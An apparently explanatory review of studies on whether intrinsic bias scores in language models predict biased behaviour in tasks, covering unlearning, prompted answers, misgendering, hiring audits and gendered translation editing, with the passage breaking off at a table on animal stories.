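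Orgad and colleagues give two likely reasons. They computed compression on the same texts they used to measure task bias, while CEAT used general words in unrelated sentences. Compression also measures gender specifically, whereas a name such as "Sarah" in CEAT's lists also carries information about class and culture. The first reason probably matters more, because compression did so badly when *Choose Your Lenses* measured it on WinoBias sentences for the same kind of occupation model.

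The high figures for coreference also rest on limited variety, since most of the models fall into two groups. Models trained on data with swapped genders had compression scores of about 1.5 and F1 gaps of about 2.3 points, while those trained without such swaps had scores of about 2.0 and gaps of about 7 points. Repeating each experiment with different random seeds added many data points to these two groups but few between them. Compression clearly separated the models trained on swapped data from the others, but it's less clear that it could rank models with similar amounts of bias.

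### Unlearning stereotypes before credit and income decisions

The best evidence that intrinsic debiasing can help newer models comes from a study of financial and employment predictions, which first appeared in 2025 as *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*. Its revised version, *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, trains chat models on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. The training does four things at once:

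- It lowers the probability of the stereotypical answer.
- It raises the probability of the other answer.
- It penalises the squared difference between the two probabilities.
- It keeps the model's predictions on neutral questions close to those of the original model.

The penalty on the difference is needed because ordinary unlearning can overshoot. Without the penalty, the probability Gemma 2 2B gave to the stereotypical answers fell from 81% to zero, which is also unbalanced. With the full method, the difference between the two answers fell from 0.61 to 0.09 in Gemma, from 0.56 to 0.06 in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.42 to 0.03 in Phi-3 Mini. The models' ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed.

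The researchers then used the models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, whether they were employed, and whether they were a good credit risk. They turned each row of a data table into a sentence that included the person's sex. In one setup, a simple classifier used the frozen model's embeddings. In the other, they fine-tuned the model itself. They measured the differences between men and women in accuracy, in the rate of positive predictions (demographic parity), and in error rates (equalised odds).

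The unlearned model was fairer in 47 of 54 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets, two setups and three fairness measures. Predictive accuracy didn't change significantly overall. In one of the largest improvements, the accuracy difference in employment prediction with Gemma's embeddings fell from 0.199 to 0.104. Most improvements were much smaller. In the income task, for example, the fine-tuned Llama's difference in positive predictions fell from 0.308 to 0.303, so it still predicted high earnings for men about 30 percentage points more often than for women.

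The statistical evidence is also weaker than one would expect from 54 comparisons. The study used sign tests, which count how often a measure improved but ignore by how much. The published p-values match a count over nine model-dataset pairs in the fine-tuned setup, with demographic parity and equalised odds each improving in eight (p = 0.019) and accuracy parity in seven (p = 0.089). The paper describes all three improvements as significant, including the one in accuracy parity. The nine pairs also aren't fully independent, because they share three models and three datasets.

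Combining unlearning with gender-swapped task data often helped more than either alone. With Llama's embeddings, swapping genders in the employment data left a demographic parity difference of 0.080, and adding unlearning reduced it to 0.014. Tokpo and colleagues also got their best recall results for BERT by debiasing both the pre-trained model and the task data.

The favourable result may depend on how close the training questions were to the tasks. Unlearning a link between women and unpaid loans removes an association that could directly affect a credit decision, especially when the input states the person's sex. By contrast, Steed and colleagues erased a general gender direction and then gave the model biographies without pronouns. The newer study also compared only men and women and used only data from tables, so it doesn't show whether unlearning would make a model's rankings or stories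 fairer.

The improvement wasn't reliable even on credit tasks. Unlearning cut Llama's preference for stereotypical answers by about 90%, but after fine-tuning on the small German credit dataset, its difference in positive predictions between groups rose from 0.050 to 0.118 and its equalised-odds difference rose from 0.130 to 0.240.

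## Comparing probabilities, prompted answers and longer text from the same models

After fine-tuning, it's hard to tell how much of a system's bias came from the pre-trained model and how much from the task data. Prompting avoids this problem because it leaves the weights unchanged. Researchers can read word probabilities from a model and then have the same model answer questions or write text, so any difference between the scores comes from how they ran and scored the tests.

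Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple used this approach and found the strongest evidence so far for bias transfer. They gave WinoBias sentences to four instruction-tuned models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. For the intrinsic score, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two jobs as its next words. For the task score, they turned the same sentence into a multiple-choice question and checked which job the model chose.

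Both methods score a job by how much more often the model picks it when the pronoun is male. If a model picks "carpenter" in 70% of the relevant sentences with "he" and 30% of those with "she", the job scores 40 points. A job the model picks more often with "she" gets a negative score. The model's overall bias is the average of these scores across the 40 jobs in WinoBias, ignoring their signs.

In all four models, the jobs' scores from word probabilities correlated with their scores from prompted answers at 0.94 or higher. Every job leaned the same way under both methods, except "baker" in one test of Mistral. Having Llama 3 8B reason step by step before answering changed little, and the correlation was still at least 0.97. Versions of Mistral and Falcon without instruction tuning gave similar results (0.96 to 0.98), so instruction tuning doesn't explain the link.

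These correlations are much higher than those in the studies of fine-tuned models, but the two tests were also much more alike. Both used the same sentences and essentially the same question, in different formats. Sivakumar and colleagues matched them deliberately because earlier studies had used different metrics for the two sides, and that mismatch could have caused a low correlation. Their result shows that the pattern of bias persists when the format changes, but not that WEAT or StereoSet would predict a chat model's answers.

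The choice of jobs also raises the correlation. WinoBias has 20 jobs with a male majority and 20 with a female majority, so a correlation across all 40 can be high just because both methods separate the two groups. Suppose the word-probability scores average about +30 for male-majority jobs and −30 for female-majority jobs, while the prompted-answer scores average about +20 and −20. If the scores varied independently at random around these averages, with standard deviations of 8 and 5 points, the overall correlation would be 0.94, even though the two methods would be unrelated within each group. The real scores are probably less neatly grouped, but correlations within each group would have been a harder test of whether the methods agree.

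The size of the bias changed more than its pattern across jobs. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 21.96% for word probabilities to 9.88% for prompted answers, but the two measures had a correlation of 0.94 across jobs. The table compares all four models using prompts with three worked examples.

| Model | Bias in word probabilities | Bias in prompted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0% | 11.2% |
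| Falcon 40B | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9% | 25.7% |

Of the four models, Llama 3 8B looked the most biased by its word probabilities but was the second least biased when prompted. Four models are too few to show whether the two rankings generally agree, and three of the prompted scores are close together. Still, someone choosing the less biased of Llama 3 8B and Falcon would have picked a different model depending on the test.

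The same study looked at groups other than men and women, using questions from BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions about people. In Llama 3 8B, the correlation between the two kinds of score was at least 0.99 for socioeconomic status, 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. The figure for age means very little because it covers only two groups, "old" and "not old", over five runs. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the correlation was bound to be near 1 or −1 unless the runs differed a lot. Sivakumar and colleagues also reported only the categories with statistically significant results, which may make transfer look more consistent than it is.

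### Changing the prompt but not the model

The instructions a developer puts before a question can greatly change the bias in a model's answers, as Sivakumar and colleagues showed by adding different text to the WinoBias questions for Llama 3 8B. Those instructions don't change the model's word-probability score for a sentence scored on its own.

| What they added | Average bias | Correlation with word-probability bias |
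|---|---|---|
| A neutral statement, such as that all people are alive | 28.9% | 0.98 |
| An instruction to be unbiased | 25.8% | 0.96 |
| A second prompt asking the model to remove bias from its answer | 29.6% | 0.97 |
| A statement that all flutists are men and all drummers are women | 18.1% | −0.62 |
| The same statement with "most" instead of "all" | 9.3% | −0.47 |
| A first round with neutral placeholders, then the original words | 5.7% | 0.69 |

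Telling the model to be unbiased barely helped, but a false claim about musicians reversed the pattern for jobs the claim didn't mention. The version with "all" overcorrected, and the model got 95.4% of the anti-stereotypical sentences right but only 80.5% of the pro-stereotypical ones. The version with "most" was both fairer and more accurate, at 96.6% and 95.4%.

None of these methods worked reliably across models. Falcon's correlation was still 0.87 with the "all" statement and 0.93 with the placeholder method. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning respond better to such prompts, because the two Llama models scored highest on a general reasoning test. This is a guess based on four models, and the placeholder method worked better on the smaller Llama than on the larger one.

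Worked examples also changed the amount of bias. Llama 3 8B's average bias was 30.6% with 100 examples that followed stereotypes and 20.6% with 100 that reversed them. It fell to 15.1% when the reversed examples concentrated on the jobs with the most bias. The bias for many jobs then switched direction on sentences with a clear answer. A developer looking only at the correlation with the word-probability scores would have missed this, because it was still 0.91. The ambiguous sentences dominated that result, since their biases were larger and kept their old direction.

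Sivakumar and colleagues looked for a shared mechanism in Mistral's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words the model draws on, though they don't claim that the word-probability bias causes the bias in the answers. Most of the 1,024 heads behaved almost identically in both settings. Replacing the output of the ten most biased heads with their average output lowered the word-probability bias from 34% to 27%. If the same change also reduced the bias in prompted answers, that would be good evidence of a common cause.

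A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to the bias in its answers either. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) had five open models explain their answers to BBQ questions. In most cases the correlation between bias in the explanation and bias in the answer was below 0.6. Labelling errors may account for part of the mismatch, since the study used another language model, Llama 3 70B, to label which explanations were biased. The explanations do seem to influence the answers, because adding unbiased reasoning to the prompt made all five models' answers less biased.

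### Filling a blank and writing freely

Sivakumar and colleagues had the models pick their prompted answers from a list of options. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared word probabilities with free writing in a study of misgendering. In most tests, misgendering means using the wrong pronoun for someone whose pronouns the text has already given.

They used three existing datasets and six models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families. In one dataset, MISGENDERED, a typical item states that Reise's pronouns are "xe/xem/xyrs" and that Reise was very stoic, then continues with a sentence whose first word is missing. The researchers tested each item in two ways:

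1. Fill the blank with "he", "she", "they" and "xe" in turn, and take the version of the whole text that the model finds most likely, adjusted for length.
2. Cut the text off before the blank, let the model write 50 tokens, and take the first pronoun it uses.

They did the reverse with TANGO, a dataset made for testing free writing. They let the model continue each text, then put each of the four pronouns into its continuation in turn and compared the probabilities.

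The two methods disagreed on 20.2% of items overall and on 24.2% of items with "xe". A 20% disagreement rate is hard to interpret on its own, because two methods with unrelated results could produce a similar rate. If each method found the right pronoun 90% of the time and their results were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and disagree on 18%.

Subramonian and colleagues therefore also computed a correlation for yes-or-no results, which corrects for this. On MISGENDERED it was close to zero for nearly every model and pronoun, ranging from −0.05 to 0.18. A model's preference for the right pronoun in the blank barely predicted whether it would use that pronoun in its own text. No correlation could be computed for the larger Mixtral model on "xe" because it filled every blank correctly.

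On TANGO the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.76. Subramonian and colleagues infer that the models would rarely write sentences like those in the other two datasets, so the probabilities of those sentences are a poor guide to what the models write. This is probably right, but some of the agreement on TANGO is built in. The sentence in the probability test came from the model's own continuation, so whatever led the model to a pronoun was still there when the researchers scored the alternatives.

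The mathematics also explains how one model can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose that after the remark about Reise, the model gives "he" a probability of 50%, "xe" 40%, and the other two pronouns 5% each. Suppose also that the rest of the sentence has a probability of 0.002 after "he" and 0.003 after each of the others. The probability test multiplies the two numbers, which gives 0.0010 for "he" and 0.0012 for "xe", so the model passes. When it writes freely, it has to choose the pronoun before it has written the rest, and it will choose "xe" only 40% of the time. In general, if p* is the pronoun that wins the probability test, and the model's next word is a pronoun, the chance that the two tests pick different pronouns is:

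1 − P(p* | the words before the blank) / (sum of the probabilities of all four pronouns after the same words)

In the example, this is 1 − 0.40/1, or 60%. The tests will agree most of the time only if one pronoun is much more probable than the others and the end of the sentence doesn't change which one is most probable.

Two of the researchers then read 2,400 of the generated texts and found problems that neither automatic method could detect. Some texts began with the right pronoun and switched to a wrong one later. In others, the first pronoun referred to somebody else. The automatic rule also passed one text about a user of "xe" that consisted of the numbers 2 to 12. Some models avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name, which the rule counted as correct. Llama 70B avoided pronouns this way especially often for people who use "xe", although it handled the other pronouns well. Avoiding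 a pronoun may be better than getting it wrong, but counting it as correct hides the difference in how the model writes about these people.

The readers also found gendered nouns that nothing in the prompt had suggested. When the prompt gave Elizabeth's pronouns as "he/him/his", some models still called Elizabeth a girl. A test that checks only pronouns would miss such wording, which could easily upset the person described. Subramonian and colleagues add that whether a gendered noun is wrong depends on the individual, so a longer list of forbidden words wouldn't fully solve the problem.

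The probability test is still useful for systems that use a language model to rank existing sentences, as when a speech recogniser chooses between possible transcripts. For those systems, comparing the probabilities of complete sentences is a more realistic test than asking the model to write freely.

### Short tests and bedtime stories

Lum and colleagues examined whether a short test would help a developer choose the least biased model for a writing task. They compared three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. In one short test, they asked each model who the pronoun in a WinoBias sentence refers to and measured the probabilities of the two jobs. In the other, they measured the probabilities of male and female words after phrases such as "accountant is".

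For the realistic tests, the models wrote three kinds of text about people in the same 40 jobs:

- Bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have the job, up to 1,000 tokens long.
- User personas, the short sketches of imaginary customers that designers use when planning a product.
- Simple paragraphs for people learning English.

The researchers generated 30 texts of each kind per job with each Llama model and 64 with each Flan-PaLM model. They classed a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and otherwise as female. They summarised the results with three measures. Neutrality is the average distance between the male and female shares, skew is the average male share minus the average female share, and the stereotype score is the average share that fits the stereotype minus the average share that goes against it. Zero is ideal for all three. Here are the three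 measures for three invented models and two jobs.

| Invented model | Male engineers | Male nurses | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows stereotypes | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Writes mostly about men | 90% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Writes mostly about women | 30% | 10% | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

Lum and colleagues compared each score only with its counterpart because the scores measure different things. They took the short version of the stereotype score from the WinoBias question and the short versions of the other two scores from the "accountant is" test.

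Among the three Llama 2 models, the middle size, with 13 billion weights, was the least biased on all three short scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have chosen it. But in the nine realistic comparisons (three kinds of text with three scores each), it was the least biased only twice, on neutrality in the language exercises and on skew in the bedtime stories. Picking a size at random would have found the least biased model three times out of nine on average. The results for Flan-PaLM were similar.

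This experiment is too small to rule out a moderate relationship. The nine comparisons involve only three Llama models, and the three scores come from the same texts, so the comparisons are far from independent. Noise from sampling the texts is less of a concern. With 30 texts for each of 40 jobs, the standard error of the average skew is at most about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, so sampling noise could only change the order of models that were nearly tied.

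The short tests may have failed partly because they condition on different things. A WinoBias question gives the gender and asks for the job, whereas a story prompt gives the job and leaves the model to choose a gender. The "accountant is" test also gives the job first, but few sentences continue with "he" or "she" after that phrase. If the male words totaled 0.06% probability and the female words 0.02%, the test would show a 75% preference for men based on continuations the model would almost never write. In a bedtime story, the model may instead determine the character's gender when it picks a name for the child.

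Results on the long tasks also agreed little with one another, so nobody could have used a single short test to pick the right model for all of them. In the 2024 preprint, Lum and colleagues conclude that tests not based on realistic use are probably insufficient for assessing bias. In the July 2025 version, they write more cautiously that there may not yet be evidence to justify treating standard benchmarks as reliable proxies for real-world bias. The cautious wording fits the results better because they cover only seven models.

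### From sentence probabilities to translations

Translation allows a closer match between the two kinds of test, because researchers can measure the probability of the same sentence that the system has to produce. Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, *EuroGEST*, that could support such a comparison. It covers 16 gender stereotypes in English and 29 other European languages, and they used it to test 24 models.

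In Spanish, for example, "I am good at leading" is *Soy bueno liderando* if the speaker is a man and *Soy buena liderando* if she is a woman. The researchers compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the two versions. A model that assigns a higher probability to the masculine for leadership and to the feminine for housework has learned a stereotype. The two versions differ by only one letter, so the comparison avoids the problem of rare names that CrowS-Pairs has to correct for.

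Rowe and colleagues caution that such scores don't predict how a model will behave in a particular use. Even perfectly measured probabilities wouldn't determine the output, which also depends on how the system chooses its words. Suppose a model gives the masculine version 80% of the probability for leadership and 60% for housework. If it always outputs the likelier version, both translations will be masculine, so they will show a general preference for men but not the stereotype. If the probabilities are 55% and 45% instead, the stereotype in them is weaker, but the translations will always be masculine for leadership and feminine for housework.

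In the research talk *Do Intrinsic Bias Metrics Correlate with Downstream Performance?*, Rowe (2026) presented an initial comparison of EuroGEST scores with translations, using two instruction-tuned sizes of the multilingual model EuroLLM. The smaller model's Spanish translations used the masculine *bueno* for someone good at leading and the feminine *buena* for someone good at housework. Both choices follow the stereotype, but two examples aren't enough to tell how often the model does this.

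The English sentences don't specify the speaker's gender, so Staliūnaitė and colleagues' uncertainty measure could be a third measurement alongside the sentence probabilities and the chosen translations.

### Word associations and decisions

Many developers of closed models don't let outsiders see word probabilities. Bai and colleagues avoided this problem with a test that needs only a prompt. As Apsel and Jones (2026) describe it in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, the model gets a shuffled list of words about careers and families and puts a name, "Ben" or "Julia", next to each one. The score is the share of career words paired with Ben, plus the share of family words paired with Julia, minus 1.

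If there are seven words of each kind, and the model gives six career words to Ben and five family words to Julia, the score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.57. A model that wrote "Ben" every time would score 1 + 0 − 1, or 0, so a general preference for one name doesn't raise the score. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means the model reversed the stereotype.

Bai and colleagues' word test found significant bias in the expected direction for 15 of 21 stereotypes, in models that showed little bias when asked directly. The models also made biased choices when selecting people for jobs and other roles, so the word test might be a quick way to predict biased decisions.

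A model's association score can vary greatly with its settings. Apsel and Jones ran the 15 stereotypes with and without reasoning, 50 times each. Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 when they turned its reasoning on. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed (0.52 to 0.49), and neither did Llama 3.3 70B (0.46 both times). OpenAI's score fell from 0.41 to 0.13, but they compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. An association score measured without reasoning may therefore be a poor description of a product whose users have reasoning switched on.

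Reasoning didn't weaken associations unrelated to social groups. For example, "cause" tends to appear in negative contexts and "restore" in positive ones, though both words are neutral in meaning. So reasoning doesn't seem to suppress learned associations in general. Safety training may have taught some models to detect and avoid social stereotypes when they reason before answering, though the experiment doesn't test this directly.

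*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, from August 2026, is the most direct test of whether associations predict decisions. It used Chilean surnames, some associated with the country's elite, and eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model divided 100 points between levels of social status, such as more and less prestigious universities, based on a surname alone, which is a different test from the one by Bai and colleagues. The models also scored applicants for academic places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, using applications that were identical except for the surname.

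Seven of the eight models gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones. The difference was 62 points for Gemini, but only 7 for Llama 4 Maverick and 6 for GPT-5.4 Nano, where it wasn't significant. Elite surnames also scored higher than rare ones in every model, so rarity alone doesn't explain the effect.

The surnames made almost no difference to the decisions. For five models, including Gemini and Claude, the study showed that any advantage for elite names was smaller than 0.1 standard deviations, a limit set in advance. The only model with a detectable advantage was Llama 4 Maverick, at 0.095 standard deviations, and it had one of the weakest associations.

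Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63). With so few models, this estimate is very imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, the correlation was 0.07, with an interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.28 if the combinations are treated as independent. This makes a strong link unlikely. But the decisions showed hardly any bias, and no score can correlate well with differences that are mostly noise. Better evidence against a strong link is that models with very strong associations treated the applicants equally.

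This may depend on how much the models knew about the applicants. Each application contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and a stereotype can influence a decision more when there is little other evidence. The forced choice may also exaggerate what a model would do unprompted. When the models could answer that a surname wasn't enough to judge by, four always did. Gemini did so for every common and rare surname but assigned a status to every elite one, yet it still didn't favour elite applicants in its decisions.

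Qwen 3.7 Max showed a different bias, scoring applications with a surname lower than identical ones without a name, by 2.7 points for elite names, 3.3 for common names and 5.8 for rare ones. A test of how strongly the model links surnames with status wouldn't have predicted a penalty for all three groups.

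## Whether task scores agree with each other and with harm to users

When an intrinsic score and a task score disagree, the task score may be the wrong one. Task scores would be a good standard if different task-based tests agreed with one another and reflected what happens to people. Recent studies have checked both conditions, with mixed results.

### Ten audits of the same ten models

*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (September 2026) provides the most direct comparison. The researchers ran ten task-based tests of occupational gender bias on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Mistral Large. They rebuilt each test with 12 to 40 items and converted the results to a common scale, on which positive scores indicate a lean towards men or answers that follow the stereotype, and negative scores indicate a lean towards women.

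Two of the tests, BBQ and BiasAsker, hardly distinguished between the models, because nearly all the models gave neutral answers such as "unknown". The paper reports that the other eight tests all detected bias, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers ignored the sign of each model's average score before averaging across models. The result can't be negative, so random noise alone would push it above zero. For example, Discrim-Eval, which asks for yes-or-no decisions about people, had an average bias of 0.04 with the signs ignored and 0.00 with them kept.

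Five tests do give clear evidence, because their signed averages were well away from zero:

| Test | What the model has to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Invent a person with a given job | +0.57 |
| WinoBias | Work out who a pronoun refers to | +0.27 |
| OpinionQA | Rate opinions about work | +0.19 |
| Hiring | Choose one of two equal candidates | −0.37 |
| BiasLab | Agree or disagree with mirrored statements | −0.38 |

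The same models followed gender stereotypes when they invented people or resolved pronouns, but favoured women when they chose a candidate. They also chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, though the people they invented were mildly stereotypical in class (+0.30).

The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's W, which adds up each model's ranks across the tests and measures how widely the totals spread. W is 1 if all the tests put the models in the same order and 0 if all the models have the same total. Suppose four tests rank three models. If all four agree, the totals are 4, 8 and 12. If one test reverses the order, they are 6, 8 and 10. The squared distances from the average of 8 add up to 32 in the first case and 8 in the second, so W falls from 1 to 8/32, or 0.25.

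For the eight usable tests, W was 0.07 (p = 0.83), below the 0.12 that random rankings would have averaged. Mistral Large had the largest bias of all the models on four tests, including WinoBias and Marked Personas, but scored 0.00 in Hiring. GPT-5.2 had the smallest bias in Marked Personas and the third largest in Hiring. A company using one audit to choose between these two models could have picked either, depending on the test.

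Because the tests lean in opposite directions, some of this disagreement depends on whether "most biased" means furthest from neutral or leaning most towards men. In the published scores, models that leaned more towards men on WinoBias also tended to do so in Hiring, with a correlation of 0.54 across nine models. But most models favoured women in Hiring, so leaning towards men brought them closer to zero, and the correlation between the sizes of the two biases is −0.59. Neither correlation is significant with so few models. When the researchers ranked the models by signed score, W rose to 0.21 (p = 0.09), so the tests may partly agree on which models lean most towards men, even if they don't agree on which are furthest from neutral.

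### Noise or different kinds of bias

Tests can also disagree because their scores are too noisy. To check this, the researchers split each test's items into two halves and correlated the models' scores on them. They corrected for the shorter length of a half-test, which turns a correlation of r into 2r/(1 + r), so 0.40 becomes 0.57. The corrected correlation, a measure of the test's reliability, was highest for WinoBias (0.57) and Hiring (0.56), but only 0.11 for BiasLab and 0.04 for OpinionQA.

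A test can be unreliable because its items are poor or because the models are too similar to tell apart. The researchers therefore added six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and reran most of the tests. Reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas. It also rose for BiasLab, to 0.22, and for OpinionQA, to 0.13. The tests' rankings of the models still didn't agree. W was 0.13 for all 16 models and 0.11 for the six added models alone, and neither figure was distinguishable from chance. The researchers favor the explanation that the tests measure different things.

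This control is limited because most of the tests remained very noisy. Even if two tests measure the same thing, their expected correlation is only the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For BiasLab and OpinionQA, that is √(0.22 × 0.13), or 0.17. The researchers also didn't run WinoBias and Hiring, the two most reliable tests, on the weaker models. The opposite signs in the table are better evidence that the tests measure different things. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the items, Marked Personas was positive and Hiring was negative every time, which noise can't explain.

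Longer tests would reduce noise. To reach a reliability of 0.8 on models this similar, the paper estimates that Hiring would need about 38 items instead of 12, and BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32. But two very reliable tests could still rank the models differently if one measures invented characters and the other hiring choices.

The rankings also leave out refusals, which may be the best answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every gender item in Hiring because it would not decide based on names alone, so the researchers could not score it and dropped it from the ranking.

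The study observed no harm to a real applicant. If an employer used a model this way, equally qualified men and candidates from wealthier backgrounds would probably lose out. But Hiring removes almost everything else an employer would consider, and the study of Chilean surnames and status found hardly any bias when applications contained relevant evidence.

### The same questions in 22 formats

A single test can also give conflicting results. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) changed only the presentation of the benchmark questions. They used 11 formats for the possible answers, including letters, numbers, bullets and no list, and asked for the answer either before or after the reasons. They ran each of the 22 resulting versions five times on 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

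The most extreme case was GLM 4.7 Flash on BBQ questions about physical appearance. Its bias score was 0.122 in one format and −0.002 in another, a 57-fold difference in size and a change of sign. The scale runs from −1 to 1, with 0 the fairest. The two scores differ by about 0.12, and the ratio is large mainly because the second score is almost zero. The model's highest and lowest published scores have opposite signs in four cases, and in each of them the score closer to zero is within about 0.005 of it. These results show that a format can make a biased model look fair, but not that it can make the model look clearly biased the other way. The model's score on ambiguous questions about age changed more, from 0.04 to 0.20, although the ratio was smaller.

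For each model and category, Tang and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the format. The median was 55% for BBQ questions with a clear answer and 61% for ambiguous ones. With 22 formats and five runs of each, chance alone would give about 19%, so format does affect the scores. But the rest of the variation is only between repeated runs of the same model with the same format, so the percentages don't show that format matters more than the choice of model. The model rankings are more relevant to that question. In the four examples the paper plots, models often moved between the top and the bottom of the ranking when the format changed.

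### Watching which model gives way

Tang and colleagues propose measuring how a model behaves in conversation instead of scoring its answers:

1. Two copies of the same model answer a benchmark question. The prompt gives one copy an identity, such as "You are a Black physician", and gives the other none.
2. Each copy sees both answers and answers again.
3. If the two answers differed, the researchers record whether each copy switches to the other's answer.
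4. They repeat the conversation with another identity, keep everything else the same, and subtract one switching rate from the other.

If the first copy gives way in 30% of disagreements as a Black physician and 40% as a white one, the difference is −10 percentage points. A second measure compares how much more or less often the copy without an identity gives way once it is told the first copy's assigned identity.

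The researchers ran about 8 million conversations with eight open models, using questions from three benchmarks. For six combinations of model and identity pair, the first measure gave a significant difference on all three benchmarks. In all six, the copy gave way less often as a Black, older or female person than as a white, young or male one. Most of these results came from the Ministral 3 and Qwen3 models. On the second measure, only GLM 4.7 Flash showed a consistent difference between groups. It gave way more often to a Black partner than to a white one, and more often to a woman than to a man.

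The same pattern appeared with three sets of questions, which is encouraging because ordinary bias scores often differ from one set to another. But the conversations all used one format, with no list of answers to choose from and the reasons given before the answer. The researchers argue that any effect of the format cancels out when they subtract the two rates. It does so only if the format affects both identities equally, which they could have tested by running the conversations in other formats.

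The measure also does not account for whether the chatbot was right to give way. A chatbot that yields more readily to Black users would serve them worse when they are mistaken, but better when the chatbot is mistaken. The study observed unequal treatment of invented identities, so any harm to users is an inference.

### The work of correcting a translation

Experiments with people can measure harm to users directly, but they are rare. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) found 105 papers on gender in machine translation, only 24 of which involved people in their assessments. In 18 of those 24, people judged a system's output rather than using the system.

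Savoldi and colleagues had 88 people correct Google's translations from English into Italian, Spanish and German. Most were professional translators, and 14 were high-school students. Two different people corrected each translation, one so that it referred to women and the other so that it referred to men. Every participant worked on both genders. The texts came from Wikipedia biographies and TED talks, with 250 sentences in each set. The table shows the total editing time in hours and minutes, and how many sentences the participants changed.

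| Text and editors | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Changed, feminine | Changed, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian biographies, gender clear in the English | 2:58 | 2:11 | 142 | 83 |
| Italian talks, gender open | 2:33 | 1:27 | 226 | 58 |
| Italian biographies, gender open | 2:38 | 0:57 | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish biographies, gender open | 2:13 | 1:13 | 242 | 93 |
| German biographies, gender open | 2:12 | 0:30 | 228 | 40 |
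| Italian biographies, gender open, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 242 | 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took 2 hours 27 minutes and the masculine ones 1 hour 8 minutes, a difference of about 19 seconds per sentence. The feminine versions also needed about three times as many edits (12.7 per 100 words against 4.0). Even when the English made the gender clear, the feminine versions took 36% longer.

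The real ratio of working times is probably smaller, because the researchers counted unchanged sentences as taking no time, although a translator still has to read them. On average, people left 186 of the 250 masculine sentences unchanged, but only 29 of the feminine ones. If reading each unchanged sentence took ten seconds, the totals would be about 2 hours 32 minutes for the feminine versions and 1 hour 39 minutes for the masculine ones. The feminine versions would then take about 50% longer, instead of more than twice as long.

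The researchers also estimated who would pay for the extra work. Under one common pricing scheme, where the rate depends on the number of edits, correcting the average Italian text of 5,629 words would cost the customer €202.63 for the feminine version and €177.30 for the masculine one, a 14% difference. If the translator charged a flat rate per word, both versions would cost €177.30, and the translator would do the extra work unpaid. The prices differ under the first scheme because its rate goes up at 10 edits per 100 words, and the feminine versions averaged 10.9. If they had needed slightly fewer edits, the price difference would have disappeared, though most of the extra work would have remained.

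Automatic bias scores reflected this work poorly. For each sentence, the researchers compared Google's output with a feminine and a masculine reference translation and took the difference in BLEU. Across sentences, this difference correlated at −0.19 with the difference in edits and −0.18 with the difference in time. The correlations are negative because a high BLEU score is good and a high number of edits is bad. The correlations for COMET were no stronger.

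However, single sentences are a hard test for BLEU, and it looks better on whole sets of text. Across the five sets that professionals corrected, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.87 between the sizes of the BLEU gap and the edit gap. Both gaps are smallest where the English made the gender clear. Five sets are too few to rely on, but BLEU may be able to identify the kinds of text that cause the most extra work. It can't show how much extra work they cause. For German, the BLEU score was 25% lower against the feminine references, while the feminine corrections took more than four times as long.

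The harm observed here is extra work, which is a difference in quality of service. The participants were not translating texts about themselves, but the researchers make the modest inference that a woman translating her own CV would face the same extra work. Someone with weaker language skills might need even longer. Clients who need feminine forms would pay more for a translation, unless the translator charges a flat rate and does the extra work unpaid. If nobody corrects the error, the translation describes the woman as a man. The difference in work would be smaller in most other kinds of text, because every sentence in the study referred to a person whose gender the translation had to show.

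### Animal stories without female characters

A story can leave out women without containing an error that a user could correct. *Neutrality Bites*, a University of Washington study, had six models continue a story that begins with an animal saying "I must go to the river". Other versions replaced the river with a farm, kitchen or store. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the prompt didn't give its gender. The researchers collected 23,800 stories and used a coreference system to find the pronouns that referred to the animal. In an earlier survey, 1,327 people had completed the river version.

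| Author | No gender | Male | Female | Male share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
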